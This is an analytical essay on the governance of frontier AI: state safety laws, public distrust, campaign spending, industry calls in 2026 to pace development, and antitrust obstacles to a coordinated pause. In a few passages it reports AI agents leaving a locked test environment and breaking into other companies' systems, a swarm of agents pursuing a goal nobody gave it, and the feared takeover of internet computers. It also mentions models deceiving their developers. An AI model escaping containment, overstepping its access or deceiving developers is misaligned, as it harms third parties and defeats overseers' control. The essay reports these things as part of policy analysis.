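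The disadvantage was that the public had to trust INPO's judgment. When 80% to 90% of sites get one of the top two grades, the plants may be excellent or the grading may be lenient, and an outsider without the reports can't tell which. INPO deterred bad conduct but barely tried to give non-experts the usable evidence that O'Neill wanted. The oil spill commission thought that public reaction to Three Mile Island had stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years, so better safety alone did not win back permission to build.

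But the insurer could see the grades, and the NRC heard about serious problems, so people outside the plant could act on bad results. Responsible Care was much more visible, with its plant tours and advertisements, but until the reforms no outsider checked what companies reported.

### Will INPO last?

INPO has lasted 47 years, much longer than public attention to Three Mile Island, but it now faces companies that did not live through the accident. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen what INPO did for older plants.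 Insurers, which use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor, may eventually push them to join.

NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September 2026 to encourage new reactors. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, utilities may have less reason to fear INPO's referrals, and the new companies may see less reason to join.

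## US state laws on frontier AI

Electric utilities policed one another's nuclear plants with a strong federal regulator behind them. American AI developers have no such regulator because Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills aimed at frontier AI developers, and governors signed three of them. Throughout, most Americans distrusted AI companies and wanted more regulation, so the bills show how far such opinions turn into law.

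### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required companies that spent $100 million training an AI model, or $10 million modifying one, to test whether the model could enable critical harm, according to CalMatters (2024). Developers would also have needed safety protocols before training began, and a new state board would have set standards for audits. The Senate had approved the bill 32–1 in May, and the Assembly approved it 48–15. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quotes a Republican supporter, Devon Mathis: "It's time that Big Tech plays by some kind of a rule".

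OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Its author, the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, had already softened it before the final vote, partly in response to Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, a worry about misplaced trust much like O'Neill's.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach". It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents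 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it sets no standard for developers' plans.

The committee listed changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

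- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- let developers keep risk assessments of models they use only internally out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries instead
- stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

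The last change prevents California cities from doing for AI what Cambridge did for recombinant DNA in 1977. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The loss-of-control category, for example, applies only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, but a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might fall under neither.

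An alliance of advocacy groups, labor unions and Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025, with every Republican in favor, according to the California Legislature's roll call (2025). An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill became stronger in July, before the September cuts. The final votes were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

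So nearly everyone voted for some kind of AI safety law, and the industry's opposition mostly affected what was in it. The California Governor's Office (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, said the law would help build public trust. Two of its provisions could do that. One bars developers from making materially false statements about their catastrophic risks, and the other bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own plans. Both excuse good-faith mistakes. But the state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, so the public will have little evidence to tell careful developers from careless ones.

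### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version dropped the ban and cut that maximum to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

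Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, a provision that California had dropped. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

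| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Responsible Care's certification had the same flaw.

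Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). OpenAI, which had fought California's SB 1047 two years earlier, supported it too. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and OpenAI had already published a safety framework. OpenAI also had a reason to want similar laws in every state. Its representative told a Senate committee that it preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. The law firm Crowell & Moring called the result "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

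This looks like a later stage of the forestalling model, in which companies accept a mild law once they expect some law to pass. The threat of stricter rules may have contributed to their acceptance, but so may the wish to avoid 50 different sets of state rules.

### Why popular bills lost their strongest parts

The low priority Americans gave AI helps explain why their support for regulation did not keep the audits in SB 53. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but only 7% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026, support for more regulation had risen to 66%, and the share putting AI in their top five had tripled.

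| | Share putting AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

AI was then level with crime and taxes. But 41% of respondents chose healthcare, 44% chose the economy and jobs, and 61% chose inflation and living costs.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters who share the opinions of Navigator's October respondents, so 66,000 want more regulation and 12,000 want less. If 1% of each group votes on this issue alone, a legislator who backs a strict bill gains 660 votes and loses 120, a net gain of 540. If an industry-funded campaign would take 1,000 votes from that legislator, opposing the bill is safer. If 3% of each group votes on this issue alone, the net gain is 1,620 and supporting the bill is safer, even though opinions about AI have not changed. The 1% and 3% figures are invented, and naming AI as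 one of five priorities is a weaker commitment than voting on it.

Low salience matters even more for a bill's details. A legislator can vote for a bill called an AI safety law, which most voters like, and also vote to remove its audit requirement, which hardly any voter will hear about. A company that would have to pay for the audits will notice, and it can afford to send someone to every committee hearing.

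The dates suggest that voters did not push these laws through. California and New York finished theirs when very few people considered AI a priority, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, before that number rose most steeply. Advocacy groups and a few committed legislators were mostly responsible for getting the laws passed. Public distrust probably made it safe for legislators to vote yes, a smaller contribution than pause campaigners hope for. The laws are fairly precise and both parties voted for them, which gives some support to Leicht's preference for quiet negotiation. But the lack of public attention also made it easier for industry groups to get the audits removed.

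### The fight over federal pre-emption

Companies did worse when they tried to stop state laws altogether. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also pressed for national rules that would limit state laws. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Nonprofit groups, elected officials and policy experts campaigned against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

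AI was not a leading issue for voters that summer, so companies can lose even when an issue has low salience. Their opponents were already organized and included state officials whose own powers were at stake. Senators were also less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed, and said in September that the proposal would return.

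In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding for states that had them. It exempted laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchasing. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law, but Congress had not passed one when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. On signing it, Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests". State officials were thus using public distrust of the federal government to justify their own laws.

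Trump's statements on AI shifted in the autumn of 2026. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026) and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*). In October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In a Reuters-Ipsos poll that month, 56% of registered voters disapproved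 of his handling of AI and 26% approved.

### Between the parties or within them?

In the state legislatures, disagreement has mostly been within the parties. In California, a Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill, and every Republican state senator voted for the early version of SB 53. In Illinois, most Republicans voted for audits. The polls on trust showed that majorities of both parties' supporters want more regulation. The clearest division is between politicians who want a single set of light national rules and those who want strong rules now, from the states if necessary. Republicans in Congress and the White House have led the first group, but many Republican voters and state legislators disagree with them.

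This could change, because the president is now associated with one side. Since Trump took office, Democrats' confidence in federal regulation has fallen and Republicans' has risen. If Democrats campaign against AI companies as allies of the president, some Republican voters may start defending the companies, which would make it harder for a bill like SB 315 to win Republican votes. The November 2026 midterm elections were the first real test of AI as a campaign issue.

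### Campaign money and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, competed over AI policy. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Together, the two networks spent $79 million on 68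 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who pushed them, Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. The group's main target was Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry did not target him in the same way, according to WYSU (2026).

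Leading the Future therefore helped replace one supporter of the law with another. It may have had more success in discouraging legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but that is hard to measure. There is some evidence against a strong effect, since Pritzker signed SB 315 two weeks after the primary, and in September Newsom signed two bills setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

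Both networks became more cautious before the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. According to the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, most of their advertisements did not mention AI and dealt instead with healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. This suggests that the industry did not expect voters to agree with it about AI.

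The largest investment in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's affiliates spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who had used the nickname "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

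These results don't show how much the spending affected the races. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races often lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Super PACs can also make themselves look powerful by backing safe candidates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups, advertised for the winner in 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favorite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races. A study of the money's effect would have to compare similar races with and without it. The New York primary suggests only that about $23 million from both sides did not produce a clear verdict on AI regulation.

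Political spending in support of AI safety also created some distrust. Public First's Democratic arm spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, an incumbent in North Carolina, defeat a challenger who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) treated this as the same corporate interference as other AI industry spending. Voters who distrust AI companies may see little difference between a company that spends money to support regulation and one that spends it to prevent regulation.

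### Data centers, where distrust had more effect

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, had called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to a data center sales tax exemption that one research group expects to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

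Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and who decides what companies build nearby, which have little to do with frontier safety. A ban in one Ohio town does not require any developer to test a model, and the developer can build in another town. If enough places passed bans, the shortage of computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally, and it would end wherever a town lifted its ban.

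Data centers are also a much easier target for distrustful people. Neighbors already know one another, the site is visible, and they can vote on it directly. They can see for themselves whether their decision was carried out, whereas a frontier safety law requires them to trust an agency, an auditor and a confidential report. The 41% or more of Americans who want regulation but doubt the government can manage it have good reason to prefer simply refusing a data center.

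Public distrust of AI companies has so far done far more to block data centers than to strengthen safety rules. The three state laws are an improvement, since before 2026 developers could drop their published safety plans without breaking any law. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they have decided to do, and the public had little part in writing them. Anger about data centers might still lead to broader oversight. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas they would receive.

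The sponsors of three of the strongest AI laws in the country do not think those laws are enough, and they have asked the companies for help. In their September 2026 call for a pacing framework, Bores, Wiener and three colleagues wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. They added that an agreement to pace development should not replace government action.

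## The AI companies' 2026 calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic began saying that it would slow down if its rivals did. Three months later, five state legislators asked AI companies to agree on a pace for their work. The idea of a joint halt was older and came from outside the companies. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

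Felstead, who studies antitrust law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the letter failed because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought at the time that a pause made little sense because safety researchers would have had little to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models about what goes wrong.

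### Proposals from June to November

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Axios reported that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". It added that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

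In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement sought the means for a slowdown but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

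Amodei went further on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the July incident had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

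1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Elon Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

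The companies made their next appeals on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

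On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI called the limits "evolving". The blogger Downes (2026), in a post of the same title, thought this amounted to having no limits.

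### What the companies did without waiting for rivals

In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had said which upcoming model would be delayed as a result of the calls for a slowdown. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

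OpenAI had also stopped work more than once. Altman said the July breach forced the company to pause its training. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped a wider range of work on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training and evaluation of its most capable models resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

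| Measure | Length | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause of training and evaluation for its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model for AI research | 14 days | Anthropic |
| A similar wait for every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days | Congress |
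| Limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Not set | Rival developers and governments |
| A verified pause at the frontier | Not set | Rival developers in several countries |

The measures companies took alone were short, and those that could slow the whole field depended on others. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, since a company is unlikely to lose its place in the race by delaying a few weeks. OpenAI's pauses were also meant to fix its own safety failures, so they are weak evidence that it would slow down to keep a common pace.

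Anthropic's 14-day wait drew particular scorn. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. The waits would total 12 weeks under his optimistic assumption that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement took off.

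Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company could continue the research with its older models during each wait. Still, the comparison shows how much of the plan's benefit depends on Congress. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step".

### Disagreement inside the industry

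Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", and on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In September he rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

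Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that a court can trace to one company and make it pay for. It works less well for a model that escapes and does more damage than the company is worth, since bankruptcy limits what anyone can collect. It also leaves out the July signers' complaint about pressure from competitors. But his refusal matters whether or not he is right, because Meta could catch up during a slowdown it ignored.

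Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators but objected to a handful of labs being in charge. He wanted academics and more countries and companies to take part. Hassabis proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release, because they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". This plan would rely on rivals' distrust of one another for monitoring. INPO's use of engineers from other utilities was somewhat similar, but the utilities hardly competed. An AI company could use the review to copy a rival's model or find reasons to delay it.

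### Why many people doubted the companies

Critics of the July statement immediately questioned the signers' sincerity. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected that established companies wanted rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, an objection that applies even if everyone trusts the plan's sponsors.

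Anthropic had answered Sinofsky's point in June. It wrote that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead, and that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. This argument is reasonable for a long pause but overstates the risk of a short one, since both companies later stopped some work for weeks and remained competitive.

The suspicion that AI companies want a slowdown to protect themselves from competitors is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A rule that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader most. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want him to set the pace.

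David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that it imposes fixed costs that big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. In a hypothetical case where audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 40% for a startup earning $50 million.

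Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies from most duties, as the three state laws do. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, and a law strict enough to cover them would have some of the effects Sacks fears.

Amodei's other positions count somewhat against the charge of capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the November essay he opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and any reduction in companies' liability for the harm they cause. Other AI companies had lobbied for federal pre-emption in 2025, so he was giving up something the industry valued. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points, but thought Anthropic was drawing others into a race to superintelligence in the name of setting them a good example.

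Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic, but Karpf's distrust leads him to question whether the industry should regulate itself, while Sacks uses his to argue against the regulation Anthropic proposes. Distrust of a company therefore doesn't predict whether someone will support a slowdown. That support depends partly on whether they think the danger is real and whom they would trust to deal with it.

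### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February 2026 the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

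The complaint about February matters for the slowdown proposals because by August, when Senator Sanders reminded Anthropic of its 2023 pledge, the company had replaced promises about its own conduct with an offer that depended on its rivals. The offer may be more realistic, given the competition, but people will be less likely to believe a company's next promise after it has withdrawn one.

Baron's model of activism helps explain why campaigners singled out Anthropic, the company with the most detailed plan for slowing down. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had built its reputation on safety, so it had more to lose than a company that had promised less. The statement could push Anthropic to do more, but it could also lead other developers to conclude that saying little is safer, because admitting danger and making commitments exposes them to charges of hypocrisy.

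Twelve days later Amodei defended the company's strategy and did not concede the charge. He wrote in an essay that Anthropic had tried to show other companies that responsible practices were possible, and had several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He also disclosed the delay to the next model. The statement may not have caused the delay, because concern was also growing inside the companies. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released.

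### How politicians replied

The Trump administration had already held back frontier models that summer without any agreement between companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The administration had published few rules for doing this. These cases show that the US government can stop a release, but the controls limited who could use finished models, while the companies were asking for limits on how fast they trained new ones.

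In September Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". President Trump's "hoax" remark came two days after Amodei's essay. On September 29 he nevertheless brought technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called the voluntary agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

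*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had refused a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, took part and spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord, like Responsible Care in its early years, is a set of shared promises from an unpopular industry, with no stated penalty for breaking them. Unlike that program, it provides for independent audits from the start, and the White House was considering giving it legal force.

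By early December, the companies had been asking for help for six months. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September essay.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Even companies that trusted one another completely would have trouble agreeing to slow down together, because American antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the justification. For example, a town's bakers could not defend an agreement to bake less bread by showing that they meant to improve the town's health.

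Felstead thinks that a court could treat a coordinated pause in the same way, since developers would be agreeing to stop making and selling products. He compares the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, because the legal risk depends on the design. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but he doubts that this would achieve much. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

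A pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and penalties to work, but those same features prove to a court that an agreement exists. A company's lawyers would therefore have to advise against the provisions that O'Neill or Tirole would want.

Safety may not be an accepted defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, since its worst risks fall on people who are not its customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and even one that won might spend years in court.

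On September 16, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman had said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Five days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm their paying customers. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million if tripled.

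Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that antitrust law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Joint testing standards or shared incident reports are probably much easier to defend than a joint decision to train more slowly. So the law may allow milder forms of coordination while threatening the coordinated slowdown that Amodei considers urgent.

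The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. This guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those who sued in September. Congress could go further and require developers to stop when their models reach set levels of capability. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

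### Is it harder to exempt companies that people distrust?

Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a measure between guidance and a legal duty, so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to make private deals, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Critics of corporate power shared his doubts, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

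It is hard to give distrusted companies an antitrust exemption because the public would have to rely on them without checking. Rivals allowed to meet to discuss how fast to train models could also discuss prices or which customers to serve, and anyone who doubts their motives will expect them to. A legal duty to slow down requires much less trust in the companies, since they would not choose the terms. But it requires trust in the government that writes and enforces the law, and most Americans lack that too.

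One might therefore expect distrust to move officials from the exemption toward the legal duty. So far it has moved the Trump administration away from the exemption but not toward the duty, because the president also opposes robust regulation. This outcome suits developers who don't want to slow down. The others are still offering, as they were in June, to stop if someone else makes it possible.

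Some conditions could make an exemption acceptable to people who distrust the companies. Felstead argues for a narrow mechanism that could not serve as cover for ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption for AI labs. Congress could, for instance, let government lawyers attend the meetings, publish every agreement, limit discussions to training and testing, and have the exemption expire after a year or two. Similarly, Biogen accepted inspections and fees in Cambridge because it needed neighbors who doubted it to let it operate.

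The reason people distrust AI companies also matters. People who think the companies are reckless have a motive to let them slow down, even through an arrangement that looks like a cartel, but people who think the companies are greedy and exaggerating the danger see the arrangement as just a cartel. The officials who have responded to the companies so far have mostly sounded like the second group.

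## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

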